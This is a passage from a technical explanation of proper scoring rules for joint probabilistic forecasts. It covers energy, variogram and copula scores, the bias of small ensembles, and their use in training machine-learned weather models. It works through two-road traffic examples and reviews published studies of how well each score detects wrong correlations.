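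Five kernels give these results on the roads:

| Kernel | Resulting score | True distribution | Independence | Strictly proper for the joint distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | Energy score | 0.380 | 0.427 | Yes |
| 1 if the cases differ, 0 if not | Half the joint Brier score | 0.295 | 0.375 | Yes, for a finite table |
| 1 − exp(−½ × squared distance) | Gaussian kernel score | 0.165 | 0.177 | Yes |
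| Distances on each road, added up | Sum of separate CRPS values | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Squared distance | Squared error of the mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |

The joint Brier score is a kernel score in which any two different cases are equally far apart. Replacing straight-line distance with the sum of the distances on each road splits the score into one part per road, so it ignores all dependence between the roads.

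For general distributions, Allen and colleagues give criteria for two kinds of ρ to produce a strictly proper score. If ρ is a metric, it must be of *strong negative type*, which means that D is zero only for equal distributions. Straight-line distance meets this criterion. If ρ is minus a bounded, positive definite kernel, the kernel must be *characteristic*, which means that averaging it over two different distributions never gives the same function. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. Because it is bounded, the score is finite however heavy a distribution's tails are, but two forecasts that both miss by a wide margin get nearly the same first term.

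A user can also choose the kernel to emphasise outcomes that matter to her. Suppose the traffic office cares most about mornings with long delays on both roads. If it scores forecasts only on those mornings, a forecaster does best by predicting long delays every day. Allen and colleagues instead apply a function v to the scenarios and the outcome before measuring distances:

E‖v(X) − v(y)‖ − ½ E‖v(X) − v(X′)‖.

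If v raises every delay under 30 minutes to 30, differences among those short delays don't affect the score, but whether long delays coincide still does. The score remains proper but is no longer strictly proper, because forecasts that differ only in short delays get the same score.

### Why small ensembles reward too little spread

Given m scenarios x₁, …, x_m, the obvious method is to treat the ensemble as a distribution that gives each scenario a probability of 1/m. The energy score with b = 1 then becomes

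(1/m) Σ ‖x_i − y‖ − (1/(2m²)) Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖,

where the second sum runs over all m² pairs. Jordan and colleagues give the same formula for the CRPS and reduce the work by sorting the scenarios, which is possible only for a single quantity.

This *plug-in* score is correct if the scenarios are the whole forecast. Usually, however, they are random draws from a wider distribution P, which is what the evaluator wants to assess. The m² pairs include each scenario paired with itself, at distance zero, so the credit for spread is too small by a factor of (m − 1)/m. On average the plug-in score therefore equals the energy score of P plus

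E‖X − X′‖ / (2m).

This extra penalty grows with the forecast's spread, so a forecaster can reduce it by drawing scenarios from a distribution that is too narrow. With only one scenario, the term that rewards spread is zero. If she is forecasting a single quantity, her penalty is then |x − y|, and she minimizes its expected value by always submitting the median of her distribution instead of a random draw.

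Suppose a delay follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster draws her scenarios from a normal distribution with the correct mean and a standard deviation of her choice. The choice with the lowest expected plug-in score is:

| Number of scenarios | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard deviation | 0 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

This upward bias also distorts comparisons between ensembles of different sizes. In the two-road example, a forecaster who draws five scenarios from the true distribution has an expected plug-in score of 0.456. A forecaster who wrongly treats the roads as independent but draws fifty scenarios has an expected score of 0.435, and so appears better because lower scores are better.

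### Fair scores

The remedy is to leave out the pairs of a scenario with itself and divide by the number of pairs that remain:

(1/m) Σ ‖x_i − y‖ − (1/(2m(m − 1))) Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖, with i ≠ j.

*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) credits this *fair* version to a 2014 paper by Christopher Ferro. The fair score's average over independent draws equals the energy score of P whenever m is at least two. The two forecasters in the roads example therefore again expect scores of 0.380 and 0.427, whatever the size of their ensembles.

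The correction assumes that the draws are independent. With two scenarios for a single quantity, the fair score is zero if the outcome falls between them, and otherwise equals the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. A forecaster who picks her own scenarios can therefore avoid any penalty by placing them very far apart. The plug-in score is the right one for hand-picked scenarios. Under it, the best two scenarios for a single quantity are the lower and upper quartiles of the true distribution.

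Even with independent draws, the fair score has a flaw that matters when a computer minimises it. If all the scenarios but one equal the outcome, the last one can take any value without changing the penalty. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, point out that such coincidences are more likely when a machine-learned model computes with rounded numbers. They therefore use an "almost fair" CRPS, which weights the fair score at 95% and the plug-in score at 5%. In the two-scenario delay example, this mixture moves the best standard deviation from 0.38 to 0.95.

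### Weather models trained on one location at a time

AIFS-CRPS is a weather model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its developers run it on past dates, score the forecasts against what happened, and adjust its parameters to improve the score. Many earlier machine-learned models minimised the squared error of a single forecast. The best forecast under that rule is the average of the possible outcomes, which spreads a storm over all the places where it might be.

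AIFS-CRPS instead receives fresh random noise for each scenario, so each one is different. In training it makes only two or four scenarios per date, which is feasible because the almost fair score removes most of the bias. The score compares the scenarios with the recorded weather separately for each variable at each grid point, and training minimises the weighted average of these values.

Lang and colleagues compared fifty scenarios from AIFS-CRPS with fifty from ECMWF's physics-based system, for forecasts made between February and September 2024. AIFS-CRPS was 5% to 20% better for most variables above the surface, though often worse at very high altitudes. Its scenarios also kept realistic fine detail after ten days, whereas the version trained on squared error had lost it. But its scenarios were too spread out outside the tropics for several variables. Lang and colleagues attribute this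 mainly to the starting conditions, which ECMWF had tuned for the physics-based system.

The training score is a sum of marginal scores, so it has the same gap as the separate scores for solar plants and roads. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) show this with sine waves in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*. In their simulation, the true pattern is a wave of fixed wavelength that starts at a random point in its cycle. The distribution of heights at any single location is the same whatever the wavelength. Over 4,000 trials with eight scenarios each, forecasts with the right wavelength and forecasts with the wrong one had the same average fair CRPS.

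Their remedy is to smooth each weather map, then score the smoothed map and the removed detail separately. With three levels of smoothing, the score identified the correct wavelength. In AIFS-CRPS, a version with two levels removed much of the spurious small-scale variation without changing the accuracy at individual locations. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports the opposite fault, too little fine detail, in models trained on the CRPS. One would expect errors in both directions if the score does not constrain the amount of fine detail.

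In *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid*, Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach for a regional model with a 2.5-kilometre grid. They break each map down into waves and apply the CRPS to the size and position of each wave as well as to the individual locations. Both methods add combinations of the grid values to the score. But the proof of strict properness needs every combination, so different joint distributions can still get the same score.

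### A good joint forecast from marginal scores

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a Google DeepMind model that recovered much of the dependence although it was trained on marginal scores alone. Its training used the fair CRPS with two scenarios per date. The paper compares FGN with GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model trained to predict the joint distribution of the weather at the next time step. FGN had a better CRPS at individual locations for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length, with an average improvement of 6.5%.

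To test the dependence, they scored quantities that combine several predictions, such as a regional average, whose distribution depends on how the weather at different places varies together. For regions between 120 and 3,828 kilometres across, FGN's CRPS was on average 8.7% better than GenCast's for averages and 7.5% better for maxima. It was also 4.8% better for wind speed, which depends on the joint distribution of the eastward and northward components. FGN predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones about as accurately three days ahead as GenCast did two days ahead, although part of this gain may come from FGN's shorter time steps.

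FGN is also larger than GenCast, and its forecasts combine four separately trained networks. Its later training includes sequences of up to eight steps, in which each predicted map becomes the input for the next. An inconsistent map can then worsen the marginal scores of later steps, so this training indirectly encourages good joint forecasts to some extent. Alet and colleagues therefore tested a single network of GenCast's size, trained on one step at a time. It still matched or beat GenCast's CRPS on 91% of the targets and generally did better on the combined quantities.

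The training score can't explain this success by itself. Alet and colleagues point out that a separate model for each location could minimise the CRPS everywhere and still miss every correlation between locations. They speculate that the network's design explains the success. Each step of a scenario contains about 87 million numbers, but all of its randomness comes from 32 random numbers that affect the whole map at once. The network therefore can't vary each location independently, and the easiest way to get all the marginals right may be to learn how the locations vary together.

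The same restriction may also cause an error in some of FGN's humidity maps, a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal grid. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers make neighbouring locations depend on each other too strongly, and that using slightly more numbers might remove the pattern.

*STIPP* (2026), a study of local forecasts in the French Alps, likewise finds no fundamental guarantee that a model trained on marginals captures dependence. It notes that such models have still outperformed others with a firmer theoretical basis.

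### Training on the energy score itself

If the marginal score does not determine the dependence between places, an obvious alternative is to train on the energy score. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield trained three versions of AIFS-CRPS on a coarse grid of about one degree. The first used the almost fair CRPS, and the second used the fair energy score of the whole global map. The third used energy scores computed over each grid point and its neighbours, plus a tenth of the global score. Local scores alone can miss dependence between distant places. Adding the global term restores strict properness because the sum of a proper rule and a strictly proper one is strictly proper.

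The three versions were about equally accurate outside the tropics. In the tropics, the version with local energy scores did best and the one with only the global energy score did worst. In a second set of experiments with smaller models, the global energy score controlled small-scale variation no better than the CRPS. Lang and colleagues connect this with earlier findings, disputed by Ziel and Berk, that the energy score can be insensitive to correlations when there are many quantities.

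Scoring several spatial scales separately helped much more, and the weight given to each scale mattered more than the choice between the CRPS and an energy score. ECMWF's operational version of the model now uses the multi-scale score. The experiments used small models and short training, so the differences might be smaller with larger models.

Even the global energy score was strictly proper only for the map of a single variable at a single time. Lang and colleagues scored each variable separately and added the results, so two forecasts that differ only in how wind and temperature vary together would get the same expected penalty.

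## Scores that see only part of a joint distribution: Dawid–Sebastiani, variogram and copula scores

The energy score is strictly proper, but a forecaster can't tell from a bad energy score whether she got the averages, the spread or the dependence wrong. Other scores for joint forecasts assess only certain features, such as the correlations or the gaps between the quantities. This makes them easier to interpret, but they give some false forecasts the same expected penalty as the true one.

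### Means and covariances

The *Dawid–Sebastiani score* uses only the forecast's means, collected in a vector m, and its covariance matrix S, which contains the variance of each quantity and the covariance of each pair. The penalty is

log det S + (y − m)′ S⁻¹ (y − m).

The second term is the squared distance from the mean to the outcome, measured relative to the predicted spread. A forecaster could shrink this term by predicting a very large spread, but that would make the first term large, because the determinant of S grows with the variances. The score equals twice the log score of a normal distribution with the same means and covariances, minus a constant, but it applies to any forecast with finite variances and an invertible S.

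The two rescaled road delays from earlier have means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a true correlation of 0.8. A forecaster who gets the means and variances right but reports a correlation of r has an expected penalty of log(1 − r²) + 2(1 − 0.8r)/(1 − r²).

| Reported correlation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 (true) | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty | 2.00 | 1.31 | 0.98 | 1.29 |

The gap of 1.02 between independence and the truth is twice the gap under the log score, as it should be.

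The general proof uses the same inequality as the proof for the log score. If the true means and covariances are μ and Σ, the expected penalty is

log det S + tr(S⁻¹Σ) + (μ − m)′ S⁻¹ (μ − m),

where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. The last term is zero only if m = μ. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of S⁻¹Σ. The other two terms exceed their value for the true report by Σ(λ_i − 1 − ln λ_i). Since ln t ≤ t − 1, this sum is never negative, and it is zero only if every λ_i is 1, which means S = Σ. So the score is proper, and a report ties with the truth exactly when it has the right means and covariances.

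The Dawid–Sebastiani score can't distinguish the earlier example of two coins and whether they match from three independent coins. The two forecasts have the same means and covariances, so both get a penalty of −1.16 whatever happens, although the first rules out half of the eight combinations.

The score is strictly proper if means and covariances determine each allowed distribution, as Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) note in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*. Normal distributions and distributions over pairs of yes-or-no events meet this condition. For jams on the two roads, the expected penalty is −1.79 for the true forecast and −0.77 for the forecast that treats them as independent. If a forecaster is certain about either road, however, that road's variance is zero and S has no inverse.

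The same difficulty affects small ensembles. An evaluator who estimates S from the scenarios needs more scenarios than quantities, since otherwise the determinant is zero. Fifty weather scenarios are far too few for a map with thousands of grid points. Even when the inverse exists, a nearly singular matrix can produce extreme scores. Ziel and Berk used several simple models to forecast airline passenger numbers twelve months ahead. One model's average Dawid–Sebastiani score rose from 96 to more than 680,000 when they made its successive random errors perfectly dependent.

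### Gaps between pairs

Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the *variogram score* in 2015 to put more emphasis on dependence. For every pair of quantities, it compares the gap that the forecaster expects with the gap that occurs:

Σ w_ij ( E|X_i − X_j|^p − |y_i − y_j|^p )².

The sum here includes each pair once. The evaluator chooses the weights w_ij and the exponent p, and Allen gives ½ as a common choice for p. For spatial forecasts, the weights often decrease with the distance between two locations, because distant pairs tend to have little dependence and add mostly noise.

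With p = ½, the expected penalty for the two rescaled delays is 0.077 for the true forecast and 0.182 for one that assumes independence. Positive correlation makes the delays similar, so a forecaster who ignores it overestimates the typical gap between them.

For yes-or-no events, |y_i − y_j| is 1 if exactly one of the two events happens and 0 otherwise, so p makes no difference. In the two-road example, the variogram score is the Brier score for the question "Will exactly one road have a jam?" The true probability is 0.1, and forecasting it gives an expected penalty of 0.09. The forecaster who believes the roads are independent answers 0.5 and has an expected penalty of 0.25.

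The variogram score ignores how likely two jams are compared with none. A forecaster who is certain that every road will jam gets the same penalty as one who is certain that none will, whatever happens. For numerical quantities, adding the same constant to every component of the forecast leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the traffic office could predict an extra hour of delay on every road without affecting its score. Reversing the sign of every component has no effect either.

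The variogram score uses only the mean of |X_i − X_j|^p for each pair, so it doesn't capture the full distribution of the gaps. Allen and colleagues show that it is a kernel score whose kernel is the weighted squared distance between two outcomes' lists of gap terms. As in the table of kernels, a score based on squared distance depends only on the means. According to Pic and colleagues, Scheuerer and Hamill also suggested applying the CRPS to each gap term, which checks the term's whole distribution. Adding the same constant to every component would still not change the score.

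### Scores built by transforming and adding

Pic and colleagues describe the variogram score as a combination of two general operations. The first is *transformation*, in which the evaluator applies a function T to both the forecast p and the outcome, then scores the results with a proper rule. If outcomes follow q, the transformed outcomes follow T(q), so no forecast has a lower expected penalty than q itself. The new rule is strictly proper if the original rule is and T sends different outcomes to different values. The functions evaluators use most, such as totals and averages, send many outcomes to the same value, so the rules they produce are not strictly proper.

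These transformations can match the score to a decision. A flood agency may need the total rainfall over a river basin. The Swiss weather service bases its heat warnings on temperatures over three consecutive days, so an evaluator could score the probability that all three exceed the threshold, which depends on how the days vary together. A regional total also avoids what meteorologists call the double penalty. If a forecast puts a storm slightly in the wrong place, a score for each location penalises it where the storm was predicted and again where it occurred. A blurred forecast may then score better than a realistic one.

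Pic and colleagues prove that every kernel score is a sum, possibly infinite, of squared errors. Each error is the difference between the forecast's mean for some function of the outcome and that function's observed value. For a single quantity, the Gaussian kernel score uses the functions x^l · exp(−x²/2) for l = 0, 1, 2, .... This is how the sum can determine a whole distribution even though each term depends on only one mean of the forecast. The variogram score uses only one function for each pair of quantities, so the many distributions that share those means get the same score.

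The second operation is *aggregation*, which means adding scores together. Suppose S₁ is proper, S₂ is strictly proper and c is a positive number. For any false report p,

S₁(q, q) ≤ S₁(p, q) and S₂(q, q) < S₂(p, q).

Multiplying the second inequality by c and adding the two gives

S₁(q, q) + c·S₂(q, q) < S₁(p, q) + c·S₂(p, q),

provided the expected penalties of the honest report are finite. The sum is therefore strictly proper. An evaluator who likes the variogram score can repair it by adding an energy score, as the two roads show:

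| Report | Variogram score | Energy score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.090 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| Independence | 0.250 | 0.427 | 0.677 |
| 0.90 for both jams, 0.05 for each mixed case | 0.090 | 0.666 | 0.756 |

The third forecaster has moved all the probability of "neither" to "both". She ties with the true distribution under the variogram score and does worst under the sum.

The rule penalises such an error only through the added score, so with a tiny c it is strictly proper but barely penalises the error. Units also matter, because adding scores for quantities of different sizes can give more emphasis to the larger ones, as Bolin and Wallin found in work cited by Pic and colleagues. A sum of proper scores is strictly proper if every false report has a worse expected score than the truth on at least one of them, even if none is strictly proper alone. The three Brier scores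 for X, for Y and for both are an example.

### Copulas

A score for dependence alone needs a description of dependence that leaves out the marginals. To get one, convert each quantity to its percentile by applying its own cumulative distribution function, u_i = F_i(y_i). If F_i is the true marginal and is continuous, u_i is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The *copula* C is the joint distribution of these percentiles. A theorem that Abe Sklar published in 1959 states that every joint distribution can be written as

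F(y₁, …, y_d) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_d(y_d)),

and that the copula is unique if all the marginals are continuous. Measuring delays in hours instead of minutes, or taking their logarithms, changes the marginals but not the copula.

For yes-or-no events the copula is not unique. The jam forecast for two roads fixes only one value of the copula, C(½, ½) = 0.45, and infinitely many copulas have that value. Copula scores are therefore better suited to numerical quantities such as delays. For yes-or-no events, an evaluator can use the joint log or Brier score instead.

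The log score separates neatly into the two parts:

−ln f(y) = −Σ ln f_i(y_i) − ln c(F₁(y₁), …, F_d(y_d)),

where c is the density of the copula. For the rescaled delays, the marginal part averages 2.838 for any forecaster with the right marginals. The copula part averages −0.511 for the true forecast and is always 0 for independence, whose copula has density 1 everywhere. These parts add up to the totals of 2.327 and 2.838 given earlier.

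Ziel and Berk proposed a *marginal-copula score* that doesn't need a density, so it works for ensembles. They score each marginal separately, for example with the CRPS, and add the results to get a marginal score. They then apply another rule, preferably the energy score, to the percentiles to get a copula score, and multiply the two scores. They prefer a product to a sum because the marginal score has units, such as minutes, and the copula score has none. Converting minutes to hours would change the relative weight of the two scores in a sum, but it wouldn't change how a product ranks forecasts.

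They also consider a variogram score of the percentiles for the copula part. This score isn't strictly proper, and a very simple example shows it, although they write that none does. Suppose one forecaster believes that the delays on two roads move closely together when they are long but are unrelated when they are short. Another has the same marginals but believes the reverse, and her copula is the first forecaster's with every percentile u replaced by 1 − u. This replacement doesn't change the size of the gap between two percentiles, so both forecasters get the same score every morning. The difference between their forecasts could matter a great deal to an office that plans for the worst days.

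### Weights that depend on the outcome

Ziel and Berk state in their first theorem that the product is strictly proper if all its parts are strictly proper and the marginals are continuous. They assume that the evaluator computes the observed percentiles from the true marginals. There is a problem even under this assumption, as a simpler case shows.

Suppose an event has probability ½ and an evaluator doubles the Brier penalty whenever the event happens. A report of p then has an expected penalty of

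½ · 2(1 − p)² + ½ · p².

The honest report of ½ has an expected penalty of 0.375, but a report of ⅔ has an expected penalty of 0.333. The score penalizes errors more when the event happens, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating its probability.

In general, suppose the evaluator multiplies a strictly proper penalty S(p, j) by a weight w_j that depends on the outcome. The expected penalty is

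Σ q_j w_j S(p, j) = W · S(p, q*), where q*_j = q_j w_j / W and W = Σ q_j w_j.

W doesn't depend on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting q*, which is the true distribution with probability shifted towards the outcomes with large weights. Honest reporting is optimal only if the weight is the same for every outcome that can occur. Allen and colleagues give the corresponding formula for continuous quantities.

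They also describe a repair by Holzmann and Klar, in which the evaluator tilts the forecast in the same way before scoring it. In the example, the evaluator would convert an honest report of ½ into ⅔ and then apply the double penalty, so the forecaster again does best by reporting honestly. If some weights are zero, the repaired rule loses information. An office that counts only mornings with severe delays would check what the forecaster predicts for such mornings, but not how often she expects them. Holzmann and Klar therefore add a score for the forecast probability that a morning is severe. The repair also fails for an ensemble that contains no severe scenario, because the evaluator then has nothing to tilt.

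The same reasoning applies to the marginal-copula score. The following check was worked out here, not taken from a published paper, so it gives each step. If a forecaster reports the true copula, her copula penalty varies with the outcome but not with the marginals she reports. It therefore acts as a weight when she chooses her marginals, and it shifts her best choice away from the true ones unless, for each quantity, the average penalty is the same at every value of that quantity.

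For the energy score, the average copula penalty depends on the first delay. Suppose two delays are independent and uniformly distributed between zero and one hour. When the first delay is at its median, it is fairly close to most of the scenarios, and the penalty averages 0.194 over the possible values of the second. When the first delay is at either extreme, the average is 0.391, so errors in the first marginal count about twice as much. Dividing these averages by the overall average of 0.261 gives the tilted density, which is the forecaster's best marginal. It is 0.74 at the median and 1.50 at the extremes, while the true density is 1 everywhere. If she tilts both marginals in this way, her expected product falls from 0.0957 to 0.0951.

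The gain is less than one per cent, but any gain makes the score improper, so the theorem in the October 2019 version of Ziel and Berk's paper is false for this choice of scores. (They also subtract a constant from the copula score, which makes the weights more unequal.) Their argument relies on the product of two positive numbers increasing with each of them, which preserves the ranking when one forecast does better on both parts for a particular outcome. But properness concerns averages over outcomes, and the average of a product differs from the product of the averages whenever the two parts are correlated. Pic and colleagues repeat the claim that multiplying positive scores preserves strict properness, citing Ziel and Berk.

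The formula that Ziel and Berk use on data largely avoids the problem. They subtract the covariance between the marginal and copula scores, which turns the average of the products into the product of the two averages. If the evaluator knew the true marginals, an honest forecaster would expect the lowest value of each average, and over many forecasts she would also get the lowest product. The evaluator can then compare long records but can no longer score a single forecast. Both averages must also be positive, because a negative copula average would reward a forecaster for a larger marginal penalty. Ziel and Berk call the version with the Dawid–Sebastiani score useless for this reason.

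### Percentiles from the forecaster's own marginals

In practice nobody knows the true marginals, so the evaluator has to estimate the observed percentiles. The obvious estimate uses the forecaster's own marginals. Ziel and Berk admit that a wrong forecast can then get a better copula score than the true one. For example, if a forecaster predicts too much spread, the percentiles of the outcomes cluster around ½.

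We can calculate the size of this effect in an extreme case. Suppose again that two delays are independent and a forecaster reports their copula correctly. If her marginals are also correct, her copula energy score averages 0.261. If she keeps widening her marginals around the correct medians, every observed percentile approaches ½ and the average falls toward 0.122.

Her marginal score gets worse as she exaggerates the spread, but only very slowly at first, because the score has its minimum at the true spread. The same exaggeration moves every percentile towards ½ and lowers the copula score at a steady rate. A slightly exaggerated spread therefore beats the honest report whether the evaluator multiplies the two averages or adds them. The log score is an exception, since its marginal and copula parts add up to the joint log score, which is strictly proper.

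Ziel and Berk's remedy is to use ranks. For each quantity, the evaluator computes the observed percentile on each of the N days, ranks these percentiles from smallest to largest, and replaces the one with rank R by (2R − 1)/(2N). With five days, the new values are always 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in some order. In the example above, a forecaster who exaggerates the spread by the same factor every day moves the percentiles closer to ½ but doesn't change their order, so she gains nothing.

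The remedy assumes that errors in the marginals preserve this order. A forecaster who exaggerates the spread on some days and understates it on others can change the ranks, and Ziel and Berk don't prove that honest forecasting gives her the best expected score. Ranks also require a long record, because a single day always ranks 1 out of 1 and gets the value ½.

### Why a copula can't be scored by itself

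Fissler and Hoga (2024) prove in *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* that no score for a copula alone can make the true copula the single best report, unless the class of possible distributions is very restricted.

The proof begins with two different joint distributions that have the same copula C. Under any such score, C would be the single best report for each of them. The expected penalty under a mixture of the two is a weighted average of the expected penalties under each, so C would also be the single best report for the mixture. The mixture would therefore need to have copula C too, and it often doesn't.

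Suppose the delays on the two roads are independent in both good and bad weather, but each is between 0 and 10 minutes in good weather and between 30 and 40 minutes in bad weather. The copula is then independence in both cases. If the two kinds of weather are equally likely, uncertainty about the weather makes the delays dependent, as with the solar plants in the valley. Either both delays are short or both are long, so their percentiles are either both below ½ or both above it, with a correlation of 0.75. No score of the copula alone can make independence the only best report in each kind of weather and also make this dependent copula the best report for the mixture.

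The obstacle disappears if every distribution under consideration has the same, correct marginals. Mixing distributions then leaves the marginals unchanged, and two distributions with the same copula are identical. Fissler and Hoga show that an evaluator can then compare copulas with any strictly proper score for the joint distribution.

When marginals differ, one proposal is to keep two scores and compare them in a fixed order. The first is the sum of strictly proper scores for the marginals. The second is a strictly proper score for the copula, with percentiles computed from the forecaster's own marginals. The forecast with the lower expected marginal score ranks higher, and the copula score only breaks ties. A forecaster who exaggerates the spread to improve her copula score gets a worse expected marginal score, so the true marginals with the true copula are the only best report. However,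 a large improvement in the copula score can never make up for a small loss in the marginal score, which may not suit a user who cares mainly about dependence.

Average scores almost never tie exactly on real data, so Fissler and Hoga turn the comparison into a statistical test. They first test whether the marginal scores differ by more than chance would explain, and compare the copula scores only if they find no such difference. They choose the thresholds jointly so that the two steps together have the intended rate of false alarms.

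They applied the test to daily returns on five stock market indices over 223 days in 2022. Two standard financial models, t-DCC and t-GAS, had similar average marginal scores of −13.80 and −13.85 (lower is better). Their copula scores were −1.33 and −1.11, and according to the test, the difference between the models came from the copulas. The log score is the sum of the two parts, −15.13 for t-DCC and −14.96 for t-GAS. These totals also favour t-DCC, but readers can't tell from them that its advantage came from dependence.

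Two forecasters can tie on the marginal scores because their marginals are equally bad, and then the true copula isn't guaranteed to get the better copula score. In Fissler and Hoga's simulations, larger errors in the marginals also made differences between copulas harder to detect. They suggest checking separately that each forecaster's observed percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

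## How well each score detects wrong correlations in limited data

Strict properness concerns expected penalties, but an evaluator observes only the average penalty over the days in her records. If the true forecast's advantage is small compared with the daily variation in penalties, a wrong forecast can easily have the lower average.

In the two-road example, the jams have a correlation of 0.8. Over 30 mornings, the forecaster who assumes independence has only a 0.2% chance of getting a better total log score than the one who reports the true probabilities. If the correlation were 0.2 instead, exactly one road would jam on 40% of mornings. The log score would still be strictly proper, but the forecaster who assumes independence would have a 29% chance of getting the better total over 30 mornings, and still an 18% chance over 100.

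Let μ be the average difference between the daily penalties of a wrong forecast and the true one, and σ the standard deviation of that difference. Suppose the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. Her chance of detecting the wrong forecast from n independent days, known as the *power* of the test, is then roughly

power = Φ(√n · μ/σ − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A power of 0.8 requires about 6.2 × (σ/μ)² days. With the log score, that is 20 mornings for a correlation of 0.8 and 600 for a correlation of 0.2. Strict properness guarantees only that μ is positive.

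### The dispute over the energy score

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, argued that the energy score barely distinguishes right correlations from wrong ones. They drew 1,000 outcomes from a normal distribution of two quantities and compared a perfect forecast with flawed ones. They measured the difference by the *relative change*, the increase in the average penalty divided by the perfect forecast's penalty.

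If two quantities are perfectly correlated and the forecaster treats them as independent, the energy score rises by only 7.4%. If the true correlation is 0.8, ignoring it raises the score by less than 4%, and forecasting 0.4 raises it by less than 2%. With more quantities, ignoring a perfect correlation raises the score by more, but still by less than 15%. Pinson and Tastu call 15% an upper bound, but it doesn't cover forecasts that get the sign of the correlation wrong. For two quantities, forecasting a perfect negative correlation when the truth is a perfect positive one raises the score by 22% (π/√2 − 2).

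The score changed much more for errors in the mean than for errors in the correlations. But some of the errors in the mean were more than ten standard deviations, so the comparison doesn't show that the score neglects correlations.

The relative change in a score is also a poor guide to how well it detects wrong correlations. On the two roads with a correlation of 0.8, assuming independence raises the energy score by 12% and the joint Brier score by 27%. Yet on every morning, the difference between the two forecasters' energy penalties is 0.293 times the difference between their Brier penalties. Both μ and σ are therefore smaller by the same factor for the energy score, so the two scores detect the error equally well. For the Dawid–Sebastiani score, the relative change also depends on the units. Assuming independence for the two rescaled delays raises that score by 104%, but doubling all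 the numbers reduces the rise to 27%.

Ziel and Berk repeated the experiment with 512 observations and 16,384 scenarios per forecast. They found the same small relative changes, but they also computed the *Diebold–Mariano statistic*, which is the average difference in scores divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. When the true correlation was zero, the three scores needed these forecast correlations to reach a statistic of about 4:

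| Score | Negative side | Positive side |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Sebastiani | −0.4 or lower | 0.4 or higher |
| Energy | −0.5 or lower | 0.4 or higher |
| Variogram (p = 1) | −0.5 or lower | 0.6 or higher |

The Dawid–Sebastiani score has an advantage here because it is equivalent to the log score for normal distributions, and the energy score did almost as well. The relative change and the Diebold–Mariano statistic can rank the scores differently. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast was 0.3, the relative change was about 12% for Ziel and Berk's product of CRPS and copula energy score and 5% for the ordinary energy score, but the ordinary energy score had the larger Diebold–Mariano statistics.

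Few evaluators have 512 observations, though. The statistic grows with √n, so a value of 4 at 512 observations corresponds to about 1 at 30, giving a power of about 0.25. The log score's power would be only about 0.29. The energy score can therefore miss most errors of this size in a short record, even when it is nearly as good as the best alternative.

Ziel and Berk also tested six errors in the means, variances or correlation, chosen to raise the expected log score by the same amount so that different kinds of error could be compared fairly. With 256 observations, the average statistics ranged from about 3 to 8 for the energy score and from about 5 to 9 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The variogram score was competitive on variances and correlations but did not detect a shift in the means.

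Another of their simulations used a distribution far from normal. A household's electricity use peaks when someone showers, which happens once a day at one of three possible hours. One wrong forecast gave each hour the right probability but treated the hours as independent, so it predicted no shower on about 30% of days and three showers on about 4%. With 32 observations, the energy score detected this error and all the others they tried, while the variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores missed some. With nine possible hours and 16 observations, only the energy score still identified the true forecast, and only when the ensembles were large.

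### A test on financial data

Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, judged the energy score less favourably. They fitted eight forecasting models to daily data on eight exchange rates, eight US interest rates and eight commodity indices. Every quarter for many years, they treated each model in turn as the truth, simulated 5,000 outcomes from it and scored all eight models on those outcomes.

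They measured the *error rate*, which is how often a wrong model gets a better score than the true one on a single outcome. They also calculated the average ratio of each model's score to the true model's, a version of the relative change. The error rates below are for one choice of true model, and the ratios are averages over all eight.

| Score | Error rate | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 39–42% | 1.23 |
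| Variogram, p = ½ | 31–32% | 2.79 |
| Variogram, p = 1 | 39–42% | 5.30 |
| Variogram, p = 2 | 50–54% | 78.13 |

The variogram score with p = 2 has by far the highest ratio but also the most errors, because a few very large penalties dominate its average. Alexander and colleagues conclude that a high ratio means little without a low error rate, and they recommend p = ½ for most settings.

They acknowledge that the error rate ignores the size of each win. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.1 each day. A forecaster who always says 0 gets a better Brier score than an honest one on 90% of days, but her average score is worse, at 0.10 compared with 0.09. A low error rate on single outcomes therefore doesn't guarantee high power over many outcomes.

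Differences in how the studies measured performance and designed their tests explain much of the disagreement. Ziel and Berk tested the variogram score only with p = 1. Alexander and colleagues also found it about level with the energy score at that value, but better with p = ½. The financial models also differed mostly in their marginals. Only one pair differed in dependence alone, with one model keeping correlations constant and the other letting them change over time. With 100 outcomes instead of 5,000, even the variogram score with p = ½ often had at least a one-in-four chance of preferring the wrong model of that pair.

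### Nineteen kinds of error

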